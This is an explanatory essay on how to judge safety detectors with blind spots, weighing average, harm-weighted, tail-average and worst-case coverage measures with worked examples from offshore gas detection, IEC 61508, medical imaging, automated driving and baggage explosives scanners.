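# Worst-case and average detection coverage as tests for accepting safety monitors with blind spots

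## Blind spots and the measures of detection coverage

A detector is any sensor, alarm, classifier or monitor meant to signal a hazard. Examples include gas sensors in refineries, smoke alarms, the cameras and recognition software of a self-driving car, and the programs AI companies use to flag dangerous uses of their models. All detectors miss some events, and they rarely miss every kind at the same rate. A detector may signal nearly every event of one kind and almost none of another.

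A *hazard type* is a class of dangerous event that testers treat as one unit, such as hydrogen leaks, or the smouldering fires that some smoke alarms signal late. The *detection rate* for a type is the share of its events that the detector signals in time to be useful. A *blind spot* is a type that the detector misses far more often than other types. Regulators, plant managers and hospitals have to decide whether to accept detectors with blind spots, and much of the disagreement about these decisions is about how to combine detection rates that differ between types.

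### Misses and false alarms

A detector can fail by staying silent or sounding too late when a hazard is present (a miss), or by sounding when there is no hazard (a false alarm). Most detectors turn what they measure into a reading, such as a gas concentration or a confidence score, and sound once the reading passes a threshold that an engineer has chosen. Lowering the threshold reduces misses because the detector responds to fainter signs of a hazard, but it also causes more false alarms because more harmless readings pass the threshold.

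This trade-off limits how low the alarm on a gas detector should be set. For catalytic sensors, which oxidise gas on a heated surface, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Explosive Atmospheres Part 29 Gas Detectors* (2011), which adopts a 2007 international standard unchanged, advises against setting the alarm below 5% of the lower flammable limit for methane, or below 20% for petrol vapour. The lower flammable limit is the concentration below which gas and air cannot form an explosive mixture. At lower settings, temperature changes affect the detector more and there are more false alarms. False alarms can also reduce operators' confidence in the system. *Leak / gas detection*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, expects sites to investigate them and change the system to maintain that confidence.

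A monitor that sounds its alarm constantly detects 100% of hazards of every type, but it is useless. *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (Ceccarelli and Montecchi, 2022) compared recall, which is the detection rate, with precision, the share of detections that correspond to a real object, for nine object detectors for self-driving cars. One of the stronger networks reached high recall only with many false positives, and its precision fell quickly towards zero as its recall rose further. A coverage figure is therefore meaningful only with a stated false-alarm rate, and a fair comparison between monitors holds that rate equal.

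### Why misses cluster

Some blind spots come from the physics of the sensor. An infrared gas sensor shines a beam through the air and measures how much of it the gas absorbs. Hydrogen absorbs practically none, so the sensor misses a hydrogen leak at any concentration. Other designs have comparable gaps. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards, electrochemical cells do not work for most hydrocarbons, and photo-ionisation detectors cannot detect hydrogen, carbon monoxide or methane. Changing the technology often replaces one blind spot with another. Envirotec's *Profiling an invisible hazard equipping sites to work with hydrogen* (2025), a trade-press article, suggests catalytic or electrochemical sensors for hydrogen. But silicones, leaded petrol and sulphur compounds can poison a catalytic sensor until it loses its sensitivity, while infrared sensors are immune to poisoning.

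Placement matters as much, because a sensor can miss a hazard that lies below it. Nearly all flammable vapours are denser than air, and near a leak they may lie only a few centimetres deep or fill a trench from the bottom up. A sensor at head height misses them until they mix with the air above, so the Indian standard calls for some measurements within a centimetre of the floor. Sensors on vehicles can also miss what is near the ground. In *Can You See Me Now?*, Uecker and Zöllner (2024) simulated a car with one forward camera and two rear-facing ones on the mirrors. The car's body hid patches of ground in front of and behind it, and the blind areas were smaller at greater heights.

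The mix of cases in the training data is a third source of trouble for classifiers that learn from examples. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a model that looks for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, on chest X-rays. The model's score was the probability that it ranks a random diseased image above a random healthy one, where 0.5 is chance. It scored 0.87 overall. But 80% of the pneumothorax images in the test set showed a chest drain, the tube used to treat the condition. The model scored 0.94 on images with a drain and 0.77 on images without one. The patients without a drain are the ones in danger, because an untreated pneumothorax can kill. The term *hidden stratification* refers to such unlabelled subsets. *No Subclass Left Behind* (2020) gives a theoretical argument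 that training to minimise average error can leave results on rare subclasses arbitrarily poor.

The threshold can also create a blind spot when one setting has to cover hazards that affect the reading differently. Air contains about 20.9% oxygen, and a typical oxygen alarm sounds at 19.5%. If breathing or clean combustion has lowered the oxygen level, carbon dioxide is at about 0.8% when the alarm sounds, which is fairly safe for a short time. In a winery, fermentation adds carbon dioxide without consuming oxygen, so the same alarm doesn't sound until carbon dioxide reaches 7%, a level at which people remain conscious only briefly. The Bureau of Indian Standards records that relying on oxygen alarms to detect carbon dioxide has led to deaths.

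### The measures

For each hazard type $i$, let $f_i$ be the expected number of events over some period, $w_i$ the type's share of all events, $d_i$ the detection rate, and $c_i$ the harm caused by one missed event.

*Average coverage* weights each detection rate by how often the type occurs:

$$\sum_i w_i d_i$$

*Harm-weighted coverage* weights it by frequency times harm:

$$\frac{\sum_i f_i c_i d_i}{\sum_i f_i c_i}$$

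*Residual risk* is the harm one should expect from the events that the detector misses:

$$\sum_i f_i (1 - d_i)\, c_i$$

Harm-weighted coverage and residual risk rank any set of detectors in the same order, because residual risk equals the total harm that misses could do, $\sum_i f_i c_i$, times one minus harm-weighted coverage. The International Society of Automation (ISA, 2018) points out in its technical report on fire and gas systems that these systems usually limit the damage of an event that has already begun. So $c_i$ should be the extra harm done when an event is missed rather than detected, which is harder to estimate than a death toll. ISA also cites British data on eight years of hydrocarbon releases, in which the effective detection rate was about 60%. If every release did equal harm, detection at that rate could cut the risk by a factor of 2.5 at most.

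*Worst-case coverage* is the lowest detection rate over all the types considered:

$$\min_i d_i$$

Machine-learning researchers use the same construction under the name worst-group accuracy. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) explains it as a guide to performance if the hardest group came to dominate the cases. It requires a list of types, but not their frequencies or harms, and the result depends on how finely the types are divided. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tested a model that finds hip fractures, with an overall detection rate of 98.1%. If "hip fracture" is one type, the worst case is also 98.1%. It falls to 91.1% if the fractures are divided by location, and to 90.0% if they are divided by how visible they are. Splitting a type never changes average coverage, but it can lower the minimum and can never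 raise it. A minimum is also sensitive to unusual cases. Uecker and Zöllner averaged their blind-spot sizes over time, and warn that taking the maximum favours outliers such as an area that an object hides for a moment.

The *tail average* is a compromise between the worst case and the ordinary mean. It is the mean over a chosen share of the worst events, such as the worst 5%. In finance it is called Conditional Value at Risk, which Rockafellar and Uryasev developed for investment portfolios in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*. *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization* (Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev, 2008) gives an example with six equally likely losses. The tail average over the worst third is the mean of the two largest losses. Over the worst five-twelfths, the tail also includes half of the third-largest loss, which therefore gets half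 the weight of each of the other two. The tail average equals the ordinary mean when the tail includes all events, and the worst outcome when the tail is narrow enough.

A tail average of detection rates over the worst 5% of events is a lower bound on the average detection rate for any group of hazard types that makes up at least 5% of events, and nobody has to specify the group in advance. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (2024) uses this measure to protect groups of patients or customers above a chosen size. A tail average may also fluctuate less than a minimum. *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025) compared ways of choosing among image classifiers and found that choosing by the mean of the three worst groups mostly gave fairer results than choosing by the single worst when there were many groups.

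### An example with three hazard types

Of 100 events, 90 are of a first type, 9 of a second and 1 of a third. Detector A detects 98% of the first type, 95% of the second and 10% of the third. Detector B detects 90% of each. Both have the same false alarm rate. A missed event of the third type kills 50 people, and any other missed event kills one.

| Measure | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
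| Average coverage | 96.9% | 90% |
| Tail average, worst 25% of events | 93.4% | 90% |
| Tail average, worst 5% of events | 78% | 90% |
| Worst-case coverage | 10% | 90% |
| Harm-weighted coverage | 68.3% | 90% |
| Expected deaths per 100 events | 47.3 | 14.9 |

A misses about 3% of events and B misses 10%. But A misses 90% of the events that kill 50 people each, and these misses account for 45 of its 47.3 expected deaths.

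Two people who both judge detectors "by the average" can choose differently here, because one counts events and chooses A while the other counts deaths and chooses B. Advocates of the average usually mean the count of deaths, but critics often attack the count of events, so it helps to ask which count is meant.

B's lead in expected deaths depends on how deadly and how frequent the third type of event is, and its better worst case doesn't guarantee that lead. On the two common types, A saves 7.65 more lives than B, while B catches 0.8 more events of the third type on average. Expected deaths are therefore equal when an event of the third type kills 7.65 / 0.8, or about 10, people. If it kills only five, expected deaths are 6.8 with A and 10.4 with B, so choosing B for its better worst case means accepting more expected deaths. If it kills 50, as before, A still has fewer expected deaths when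 the third type makes up fewer than about one event in 500, and few operators know the frequency of a rare disaster to within a factor of five.

A good average guarantees little about rare types. If the mean of a quantity that cannot be negative is at most $\delta$, its mean within a subgroup of share $w$ is at most $\delta / w$. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026), a paper on software for AI agents, applies this inequality to a different quantity. A's overall miss rate is 3.15%, so its miss rate on the second type, which has a share of 9%, is at most 35%. For the third type the formula gives 315%, which sets no limit because a miss rate cannot exceed 100%. A could miss every event of any one type rarer than about 3% and still have average coverage near 97%.

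If A's operators lowered its threshold, it might detect 99%, 98% and 50% of the three types, while its false alarms rose from 100 to 500 (1% to 5%) in 10,000 checks with no hazard present. These figures are invented, but lowering a threshold generally increases both detections and false alarms. In this example, expected deaths would fall from 47.3 to 26.1, but the share of alarms that are real would fall from about half to one in six. If staff started to ignore the alarm, some of the reduction in deaths would be lost, and none of the coverage measures in the table would show it.

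Practitioners disagree over weights in the same way. In fire and gas detection, *Understanding Fire and Gas Mapping Software and Effigy* (2014), a paper by the consultancy Kenexis, describes two measures from ISA's guidance. Geographic coverage is the share of a zone's area in which the detectors can pick up a release, and scenario coverage is the share of hazard scenarios they can pick up. Both are averages. Ceccarelli and Montecchi moved towards weighting by harm. They weighted each object around a car by how close it was, how near it would pass and how soon, then ranked their nine detectors again. The order changed in 567 of 1,500 settings of the weights under the strictest rule for what counted as a detection, and in 1,425 under the loosest. The detector that led the conventional ranking lost first place in several of the comparisons they report, though the top scores were close.

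### Three positions

One position is to judge a detector by the total risk it removes, so that a blind spot matters only as much as the harm it lets through. A second is to set a *per-type minimum*, which requires the detector to reach a stated detection rate, or pass a test, on each listed hazard type, however well it does on the rest. A third is to accept a known blind spot if another *layer* covers it. A layer is one of several independent safeguards, any of which may stop a hazard that another has missed. The mix of sensor technologies that Envirotec describes as best practice in gas detection is an example of this third position.

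People who trust the estimates of $f_i$ and $c_i$ have reason to minimise residual risk. The less they trust those estimates, the stronger the case for requiring a minimum detection rate for every hazard type, provided the list of types is complete and testers can gather enough rare events to measure $d_i$. Fairness is another source of disagreement, because a hazard type may be defined by the people it affects, and a high average can then mean that the misses fall on one group. Even people who would otherwise agree on a minimum disagree about how much money, how many false alarms or how much weaker detection of common hazards to accept in order to raise the lowest detection rate. The case for leaving a blind spot in place depends on whether the other safety layer is independent or would fail on the same events.

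## The case for judging a detector by the average risk it removes

A regulator who approves a gas detector is trying to prevent deaths and injuries, and a death in a common kind of leak is as bad as a death in a rare kind. On this view, the better of two detectors is the one that leaves less risk. A rare leak that would kill 50 people counts as much as a leak that is 50 times as frequent and would kill one person.

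Meeting a minimum detection rate for a rare hazard can use up a plant's limited safety budget. Suppose a plant can afford only one of two upgrades. A toxic leak happens once in 1,000 years and kills five people if nobody detects it. New toxic-gas sensors would raise the detection rate from 10% to 80% and save 0.7 × 5 / 1,000 = 0.0035 lives a year. A flammable leak happens once in five years, and half of missed leaks kill one person. More flammable-gas sensors would raise that detection rate from 80% to 90% and save 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.01 lives a year, nearly three times as many. If the plant had to detect at least 80% of every type of leak, it would have to buy the toxic-gas sensors. Across 1,000 such plants, that rule would lead to 6.5 more deaths a year than buying the flammable-gas sensors.

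These numbers are invented, and different ones could justify buying sensors for the rare hazard. If the toxic leak killed 15 people, the toxic-gas sensors would save 0.0105 lives a year, and someone who judges by expected harm would buy them even without a rule about minimum detection rates.

The same reasoning applies to whether a plant should have detectors at all. Wiseman (2020), in *Guidance on fire, combustible gas and toxic gas detection system philosophy*, advises operators to work on eliminating and preventing leaks before they work on detecting them. British operators must reduce risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means taking a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This rule favours safety more than a plain comparison of costs and benefits would, but it still requires comparing them. Wiseman accepts that prevention can sometimes reduce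 risk so far that the rule no longer requires detectors, though he thinks most plants need them to comply.

Some operators install detectors without comparing how much risk they would remove there and elsewhere. Jones (2020), in *How do we define good practice for Fire and Gas Detector Mapping?*, describes gas detectors in a store for deodorant cans, where a leak was no more likely than in a supermarket and would probably have been too small to set them off. Another site had installed gas detectors around liquids kept too cool to give off an ignitable vapour. The money spent on these detectors could have paid for protection elsewhere.

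### Two ways to compute coverage

ISA's technical report TR84.00.07, first published in 2010 and now in a 2018 edition, is the main guide to applying this approach to fire and gas systems in process plants. Older codes prescribe equipment and spacing, so a designer can follow them without working out how much risk the system removes. Under the ISA report, the designer sets a coverage target for each part of the plant based on its risk, then calculates whether the layout meets it. The report is voluntary, and ISA says prescriptive codes remain valid.

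Geographic coverage is the share of a zone that the detectors cover. To compute it, a designer first chooses the size of hazard to detect, which for flammable gas is usually a cloud 5 metres across. That size comes from a 1993 review by Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which concluded that igniting a methane cloud less than 6 metres long should not produce a damaging pressure wave. The designer marks out the space around each detector within which such a cloud would touch it, removes the volume occupied by vessels and other solid equipment, and divides the marked space by the whole. For flame detectors, the space is a cone of vision minus the shadows behind equipment. The calculation needs only the layout of the plant and the properties of the detectors.

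Scenario coverage, the share of possible releases that the detectors would pick up, requires leak frequencies as well. Kenexis, which sells software for both calculations, describes the procedure:

1. List the places that could leak and estimate how often each does so.
2. Choose a range of hole sizes and weather conditions for each.
3. Model the gas cloud that each combination would produce.
4. Point each cloud in many directions and weight each direction by how often the wind would carry gas that way.
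5. Check whether each cloud reaches a detector.
6. Divide the total frequency of the clouds that do by the total frequency of all clouds.

In symbols, if release $j$ has frequency $f_j$, and $d_j$ is 1 when a detector picks it up and 0 otherwise, scenario coverage is

$$C = \frac{\sum_j f_j d_j}{\sum_j f_j}$$

This is average coverage calculated over releases rather than hazard types. Geographic coverage counts every cubic metre equally, whether or not anything there can leak.

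Using scenario coverage instead of geographic coverage can halve the number of detectors. Kenexis' *The Case for Scenario Coverage for Gas Detector Placement* gives the example of an offshore wellbay, the area where the wells come up through a platform, with a target of 80% coverage. Geographic coverage required 22 detectors, while scenario coverage, computed from 11,520 simulated clouds, required 11. The first of those 11 covered 13% of the releases and each later one added less. The example shows how much equipment a designer can save by ignoring places where gas is unlikely to go. But it doesn't show that 11 detectors protect the wellbay as well as 22, because the two targets measure different things. Kenexis also has an interest in selling the more elaborate calculation.

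The coverage targets depend on risk. In ISA's sample method, the designer ranks each area by its equipment, material, process conditions, likelihood of ignition and number of people present, then uses the rank to assign a grade. According to Chemical Processing's *Fire And Explosion Protection* (2022), grade A often means 90% coverage, grade B 80% and grade C 60%. ISA presents such figures as illustrations, not recommendations. The grades direct detectors to the areas where they remove the most risk, as an advocate of the average would want. But each area must also meet its own target, so coverage is averaged only within an area, and a good result in one area cannot make up for a bad result in another.

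British Standard BS 60080, published in 2020, puts less weight on fixed coverage percentages. In *Fire and Gas Mapping*, Hassan and Henson (2022) compared it with ISA's report by producing five flame detection designs for one deck of an offshore platform, two following BS 60080 and three following ISA's report. All five met the same targets of covering 90% of the high-hazard area and 80% of the medium-hazard area, but they ranged from five detectors under BS 60080 to 11 under ISA's report. The difference depended mainly on whether the designer used the same fire size for raising an alarm as for triggering automatic action. It also depended on whether the designer accepted the manufacturer's viewing distance or reduced it to allow for dirty lenses and similar problems. Both documents allow these choices, and a designer who made the BS 60080 choices under ISA's report would get a similar layout.

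"90% coverage" can describe a deck with five detectors or one with 11, depending on how the designer defines a detectable event. An approving authority that sees only the percentage can't tell which definition the designer used.

### From coverage to risk reduction

Detecting a leak doesn't by itself save anyone. The detectors have to be in the right place, the equipment has to work that day, and the response (closing valves, cutting off ignition sources, spraying water, evacuating people) has to limit the harm. Let $C$ be the coverage, $A$ the availability, meaning the probability that the equipment works when needed, and $M$ the mitigation effectiveness, meaning the probability that the response prevents the harm. If the three are independent, the system succeeds with probability $C \times A \times M$. Without it the expected harm is $R$, and with it the expected harm is $R(1 - CAM)$. The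 risk reduction factor is the ratio of the two:

$$\text{RRF} = \frac{1}{1 - C \times A \times M}$$

With coverage of 0.90, availability of 0.99 and mitigation effectiveness of 0.95, the product is 0.846. About 15% of the original risk remains, so risk falls by a factor of about 6.5.

| Coverage | Factor with A = 0.99 and M = 0.95 | Factor with A = M = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 80% | 4.0 | 5 |
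| 90% | 6.5 | 10 |
| 95% | 9.4 | 20 |
| 100% | 16.8 | no limit |

A product of probabilities can't exceed its smallest term. So if coverage is below 90%, the system fails in more than 10% of cases even when everything else is perfect, and the factor stays below 10. The same holds for availability and mitigation effectiveness. With the availability and effectiveness assumed in the table's middle column, a factor of 10 requires coverage of almost 96%.

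This limit matters in practice because ISA treats 10 as a boundary. A plant that claims a factor of up to 10 for its fire and gas system should follow a standard for alarms and interlocks, and one that claims more should also meet the stricter functional safety standard for emergency shutdown systems. A grade A area with 90% coverage can't support a claim above 10.

The formula can also be used to work out which spending reduces risk most. In the example with a factor of 6.5, more reliable electronics that raise availability from 99% to 99.9% increase the factor to only 6.9, while extra detectors that raise coverage from 90% to 95% increase it to 9.4. For this reason, ISA recommends analysing coverage at least as rigorously as hardware reliability.

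One of the calculation's two weak points is that it treats mitigation effectiveness as a single number. An article in Chemical Processing, written by a Kenexis employee, explains that this number summarizes a tree of possibilities, such as whether the water spray puts out the fire, whether a worker tries to fight it with a handheld extinguisher if the spray fails, and whether that worker gets hurt.

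The other problem is that the formula gives the true reduction in risk only if the coverage term, $C$, weights releases by harm, or if every release would do about the same harm. Scenario coverage as Kenexis computes it weights releases by frequency alone. Suppose a layout has 90% scenario coverage, but the 10% of releases it misses would cause half of the expected deaths. Even with perfect equipment and a perfect response, the system only halves the expected deaths, so its real risk reduction factor is 2, not the 10 that the formula gives. Weighting the releases by harm would correct this, but it requires another set of estimates.

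### What offshore detectors have missed

British offshore platforms provide the best public record of how gas detection performs in use, because operators report releases to HSE. Hilditch and McNay's *Addressing the Problem of Poor Gas Leak Detection Rates* analysed 2,619 gas releases from 1992 to 2015 and found that fixed gas detectors missed 48.5% of them. Other accounts of the same record give different percentages.

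| Account | Period | Major releases missed | Significant releases missed | All releases missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSE | eight years, in the 1990s | not given | not given | about 40% |
| Kenexis | data published in 2002 | more than 30% | not given | not given |
| Jones | 2001–2008 | 36% | 69% | not given |
| Hilditch and McNay | 1992–2015 | 36.2% | 45.4% | 48.5% |

HSE's classes run from minor through significant to major. The figures for major releases agree well, at a little over a third.

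The 40% is the complement of the 60% detection rate that ISA cites from HSE's *Fire and Gas Detection*, which covers all installations and all detection systems. That rate comes from early years, when detectors caught a larger share of releases. Hilditch and McNay found that detectors caught about 70% of significant releases in 1993 but averaged about 50% over the last 15 years of the data. For minor releases, the rate fell from about 60% to an average of 38% over the last ten years.

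That decline doesn't fully explain why Jones reports that detectors missed 69% of significant releases, while Hilditch and McNay report 45.4%. Jones takes his figure from HSE's *Offshore hydrocarbon releases 2001-2008*. If detectors caught only 31% of significant releases in those eight years and about 50% from 2001 to 2015, they must have caught roughly 70% in the remaining seven years, but Hilditch and McNay describe no such recovery. The two analyses probably counted different releases or different means of detection. The figure of about 36% for major releases is much safer to use than either figure for significant ones.

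When Hilditch and McNay left out minor releases, the detection rate rose only from 51.5% to 55.5%. The many small leaks that detectors aren't meant to catch therefore explain little of the low overall rate, although people in the industry often blame them. Hilditch and McNay also found no sign in the database that workers had noticed leaks before the detectors could. Some of the data look odd, though. Almost all the significant releases that detectors caught had lasted more than 90 minutes, and they suspect that reporting practices differ between classes of release.

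Kenexis attributes "many" of the missed major releases to a lack of detectors where the gas went, but gives no share. The share can't be calculated from HSE's data either, because operators don't submit detector layouts with their reports. Hilditch and McNay offer indirect evidence of how many misses come from badly placed detectors. In large-scale experiments, a 5-metre grid of detectors picked up 62 of 64 simulated releases, or 97%. Hilditch and McNay then examined 27 real layouts from 18 platforms. Only 12 used the grid approach, and only five of those reached 80% coverage, even on a generous two-dimensional calculation. Many of the other detectors stood within a metre or so of equipment, where a high-pressure jet of gas can be narrow enough to miss them.

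Placement is therefore a plausible cause of many misses. But the experimental releases were mostly large and the weather at sea is harsher, so placement can't explain the whole gap between 97% and 51.5%. The sample of layouts is also small, about 7.5% of British installations.

In the record, detectors missed 55 major releases and 639 significant ones. If a missed major release does more than about 12 times as much harm as a missed significant one, the major releases account for more of the residual risk. Weighting misses by harm might therefore put most of the effort into major releases, whereas counting them would put most of it into significant ones. Recent figures don't help much with estimating the harm. OEUK's *Quarterly HCR Stats 2025 Quarter 4* (2026), from the offshore industry's trade body, lists 67 hydrocarbon releases in 2025, of which 19 were significant and none was major.

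The record also counts against any argument for averages that relies on installed detectors cutting risk by a factor of 10, or even 5. At the recorded detection rate for major releases, 63.8%, the factor is at most 2.8, even with perfect equipment and a perfect response.

### Averages over device faults and road accidents

Engineers also use averages when they judge the reliability of the detector itself. IEC 61508, the international standard for the functional safety of electronic systems, defines *diagnostic coverage* as the share of a device's dangerous failures that its own self-tests reveal. A failure is dangerous if it would stop the device from doing its safety job, such as a dead lamp in an infrared gas sensor. With $\lambda_D$ for the rate of dangerous failures and $\lambda_{DD}$ for the rate of those that the self-tests reveal,

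$$DC = \frac{\sum \lambda_{DD}}{\sum \lambda_D}$$

Suppose that in a billion hours of operation, a sensor's lamp fails 600 times, its electronics fail 300 times and its gas inlet clogs 100 times. The self-tests reveal 99% of lamp failures, 90% of electronic failures and no clogged inlets. Diagnostic coverage is (594 + 270 + 0) / 1,000, or 86.4%. The average is respectable despite the blind spot because clogged inlets make up only a tenth of the dangerous failures.

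IEC 61508 doesn't leave the matter to such averages alone. It ranks safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL). For functions that a plant needs only occasionally, SIL 1 corresponds to a risk reduction factor of 10 to 100 and SIL 2 to one of 100 to 1,000. The usual route to a level sets *architectural constraints*, which limit the claim a designer can make for a single device however low its calculated failure rate. They depend on the safe failure fraction, the share of all failures that are either harmless to safety or revealed by self-tests:

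$$SFF = \frac{\sum \lambda_S + \sum \lambda_{DD}}{\sum \lambda_S + \sum \lambda_D}$$

Here $\lambda_S$ is the rate of safe failures, such as those that cause a needless shutdown. A complex device, such as one with a microprocessor, can't support even SIL 1 on its own if the fraction is below 60%. It can support SIL 1 if the fraction is between 60% and 90%, and SIL 2 if it is between 90% and 99%. Adding a redundant device, so that the function survives one fault, raises the limit by one level.

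These constraints protect against over-optimistic failure data, but they don't set a minimum for each kind of fault, because the safe failure fraction is another weighted average. If the sensor in the example also has 200 safe failures per billion hours, its fraction is 88.7% and it can support SIL 1 by itself. If it has 500, the fraction is 90.9% and it qualifies for SIL 2, though its self-tests are no better at finding clogged inlets. The 2010 edition of the standard added an alternative route for devices with good reliability data from the field.

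Diagnostic coverage is also easy to confuse with detector coverage. A sensor can detect nearly all of its own faults and still be mounted in a corner that gas never reaches. A review of leak detection at fuel storage sites, on the website of JOIFF, an industrial emergency responders' organisation, notes that the functional safety standards for gas detection apply to the instruments but not to their coverage. ISA wrote its report partly to fill that gap.

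The same argument from total harm appears in automated driving under the name *positive risk balance*. In 2017, an ethics commission appointed by the German government concluded that authorities should license automated driving only if it promises to cause less harm than human drivers do. BMW applied the idea to Personal Pilot L3, which German authorities approved and BMW began offering in its 7 Series in 2024. The system drives on motorways at up to 60 km/h, and the driver may look away from the road but must take over when alerted.

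To work out the balance, engineers estimate the accidents that human drivers would have in the conditions where the system operates, weight them by severity, and compare the total with the total expected when the system drives. Serious accidents are rare, so before release much of the estimate has to come from simulated traffic. The balance can be positive even if the system causes accidents that a human would have avoided. If human drivers would have 100 serious accidents, and the system prevents 60 of them but adds 10 of a new kind, 50 remain. Requiring the system to do at least as well as a human in every situation would keep it off the road and result in 50 more serious accidents.

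A risk balance also accounts for the whole vehicle and where it drives. A camera that recognises one kind of obstacle late may matter little at 60 km/h on a road without pedestrians or oncoming traffic, and the balance reflects that. But the 10 new accidents may happen to people who would otherwise have been safe, and those people can't be identified from the total. Approval didn't rest on the balance alone, because the United Nations regulation for such systems also requires them to pass tests in specified situations, which is a per-type rule.

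### Places where no leak is ever detected

Critics of coverage targets point out that an area with 80% coverage may contain a spot where no leak is ever detected. The figure could mean that the detectors catch every leak in four-fifths of the area and none in the rest, even though it sounds like an 80% chance of catching any given leak. Jones warns that percentage coverage doesn't translate directly into a probability of detection, and Bryan, Smith and Mitchell, in *Performance-based Fire and Gas Systems Engineering Handbook*, concede that even a well-designed system may miss some hazards. In 2015, a leak on the Kittiwake platform in the North Sea went undetected for 84 minutes and released 1,670 kg of flammable material.

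This objection succeeds against geographic coverage. Suppose an area is divided into five equal parts, detectors cover four of them, and a pump in the fifth accounts for 60% of the leaks. Geographic coverage is 80%, but if the gas stays where it escapes, the detectors catch only 40% of leaks. Designers can reduce the problem by calculating coverage only for the space around equipment that could leak, as Kenexis recommends. Using scenario coverage removes the problem, because coverage would then be 40% and the layout would fail.

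A layout with 80% scenario coverage can still leave one pipe joint whose leaks nobody detects. A defender of the average can reply that the joint matters in proportion to its share of the risk. Suppose leaks in the area would cause 100 units of expected harm without detectors. Leaks that the detectors miss account for 20 of those units, and the joint accounts for one of the 20. If a detector beside the joint would remove that one unit but could remove three elsewhere, putting it by the joint leaves people less safe overall. Covering every such spot also quickly becomes expensive. In the experiments that HSE describes, halving the distance between detectors shortened detection times only slightly. On a flat grid, halving it takes four times as many detectors.

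This reply depends on knowing how often the joint leaks. If the true frequency is 20 times the estimate, the joint accounts for 20 units of harm, as much as the designer expected from all the missed leaks together. Estimates for single joints come from pooled records. Koutsoudaki, Bain and colleagues ask in *Offshore release data* whether the recent fall in British releases applies to all installations or only to some, such as new ones.

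The technician who works beside the joint every day bears most of the extra risk, even though the risk is tiny when averaged over everyone on the platform. A defender of the average can accept a limit on the risk to any individual and minimise total harm within that limit. British regulators already work roughly this way and generally treat a risk of death at work above 1 in 1,000 a year as intolerable, whatever it would cost to reduce. Under such a limit, the joint can stay without a detector if it seldom leaks or if people seldom stand near it. Accepting the limit is still a concession, because it protects the person most at risk even when the money would save more lives elsewhere.

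## The case for a minimum detection rate on every hazard type

To choose a detector by its average, someone has to estimate how often each hazard occurs. A per-type minimum needs no such estimate. If a detector catches at least a share $m$ of every listed type, then for any weights $w_i$ that add up to one,

$$\sum_i w_i d_i \ge m$$

Average coverage weights the detection rate for each hazard type by its frequency, and harm-weighted coverage weights it by frequency multiplied by harm. A detector that catches at least 90% of every listed type therefore has at least 90% coverage on both measures, whether the deadliest type occurs once in ten years or once in 10,000. Nobody can guarantee a higher figure without knowing the weights, because every event might be of the type the detector misses most.

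If the shares of the three hazard types in the earlier example change to 80%, 10% and 10%, Detector A's average coverage falls from 96.9% to 88.9%, while Detector B stays at 90%. Such changes happen in practice, for example when a plant starts to store hydrogen, which its infrared sensors can't detect at all. An average computed for the old mix doesn't include this hazard.

Small errors in estimated hazard frequencies can also reverse the argument for average coverage. For the plant that could afford only one upgrade, flammable-gas sensors were the better choice if a toxic leak happened once in 1,000 years, but toxic-gas sensors would save more lives if it happened once in 300 years. No single plant has records long enough to tell these two frequencies apart.

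Frequencies are even less useful when the hazard is deliberate. A bomber who knows which explosive a baggage scanner misses can use that one every time, so past attacks are a poor guide to the next one, and the scanner's lowest detection rate for any explosive matters most. This argument is weaker if attackers can't find out which explosive the scanner misses or can't get it.

People exposed to a hazard that the detector misses gain nothing from its success with other hazards. The US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* reports that automatic braking for pedestrians reduces pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but makes a negligible difference on dark roads. Most fatal pedestrian crashes happen at night, and someone who walks home on dark roads after a late shift gets almost none of the benefit. Patients with dark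 skin can face a similar problem, because pulse oximeters are more likely to miss their low oxygen levels. A limit on individual risk, which defenders of the average can accept, would help such people only if someone had estimated their risk separately.

The last argument for a minimum is that a laboratory can check it. A coverage percentage is harder to check because it depends on the designer's assumptions, as Hassan and Henson's five designs showed. If a rule specifies the event and the required response, the laboratory can stage the event and see whether the detector responds as required. Smoke alarm standards work this way, with a separate test for each kind of fire. Somebody still has to choose the events, and how they are chosen differs greatly among the three US rules below.

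### Explosives in checked baggage

US law requires the government to certify explosives scanners before it can order airlines to use them. The scanners must detect the types and amounts of explosive that attackers would probably use to cause catastrophic damage to an airliner. *Explosives Detection Systems* (1998), a notice from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which ran the programme at the time, contains the public part of the criteria. For bulk charges (the main explosive in a bomb), a secret table sets a minimum detection rate for each category of explosive, an overall detection rate and a maximum false alarm rate. The only figure the FAA published from the table is a minimum speed of 450 bags an hour.

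*Overview of Deployed EDS Technologies* (Martz and Crawford, 2009) describes a standard with three secret thresholds. A scanner's detection rate for each category of explosive must exceed $x$, the average of those rates must exceed $y$, and its false alarm rate must be below $z$. Since $y$ is higher than $x$, a scanner that barely exceeds $x$ in every category fails. Suppose there are six categories, $x$ is 80% and $y$ is 90%. A scanner that detects 81% of one category must then average about 92% on the other five. As Martz and Crawford describe it, the average counts each category once, so regulators don't have to guess how often terrorists will use each explosive.

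The limit on false alarms makes the minimum hard to reach. The scanners use X-rays to measure an object's density, and in some models its atomic number, and sound an alarm if the values match those of a known explosive. Some harmless goods have the same values, so if a manufacturer widens the range that triggers an alarm to catch another explosive, the scanner also flags more harmless goods. Most alarms are already false, and staff have to clear each one on a screen or by inspecting the bag.

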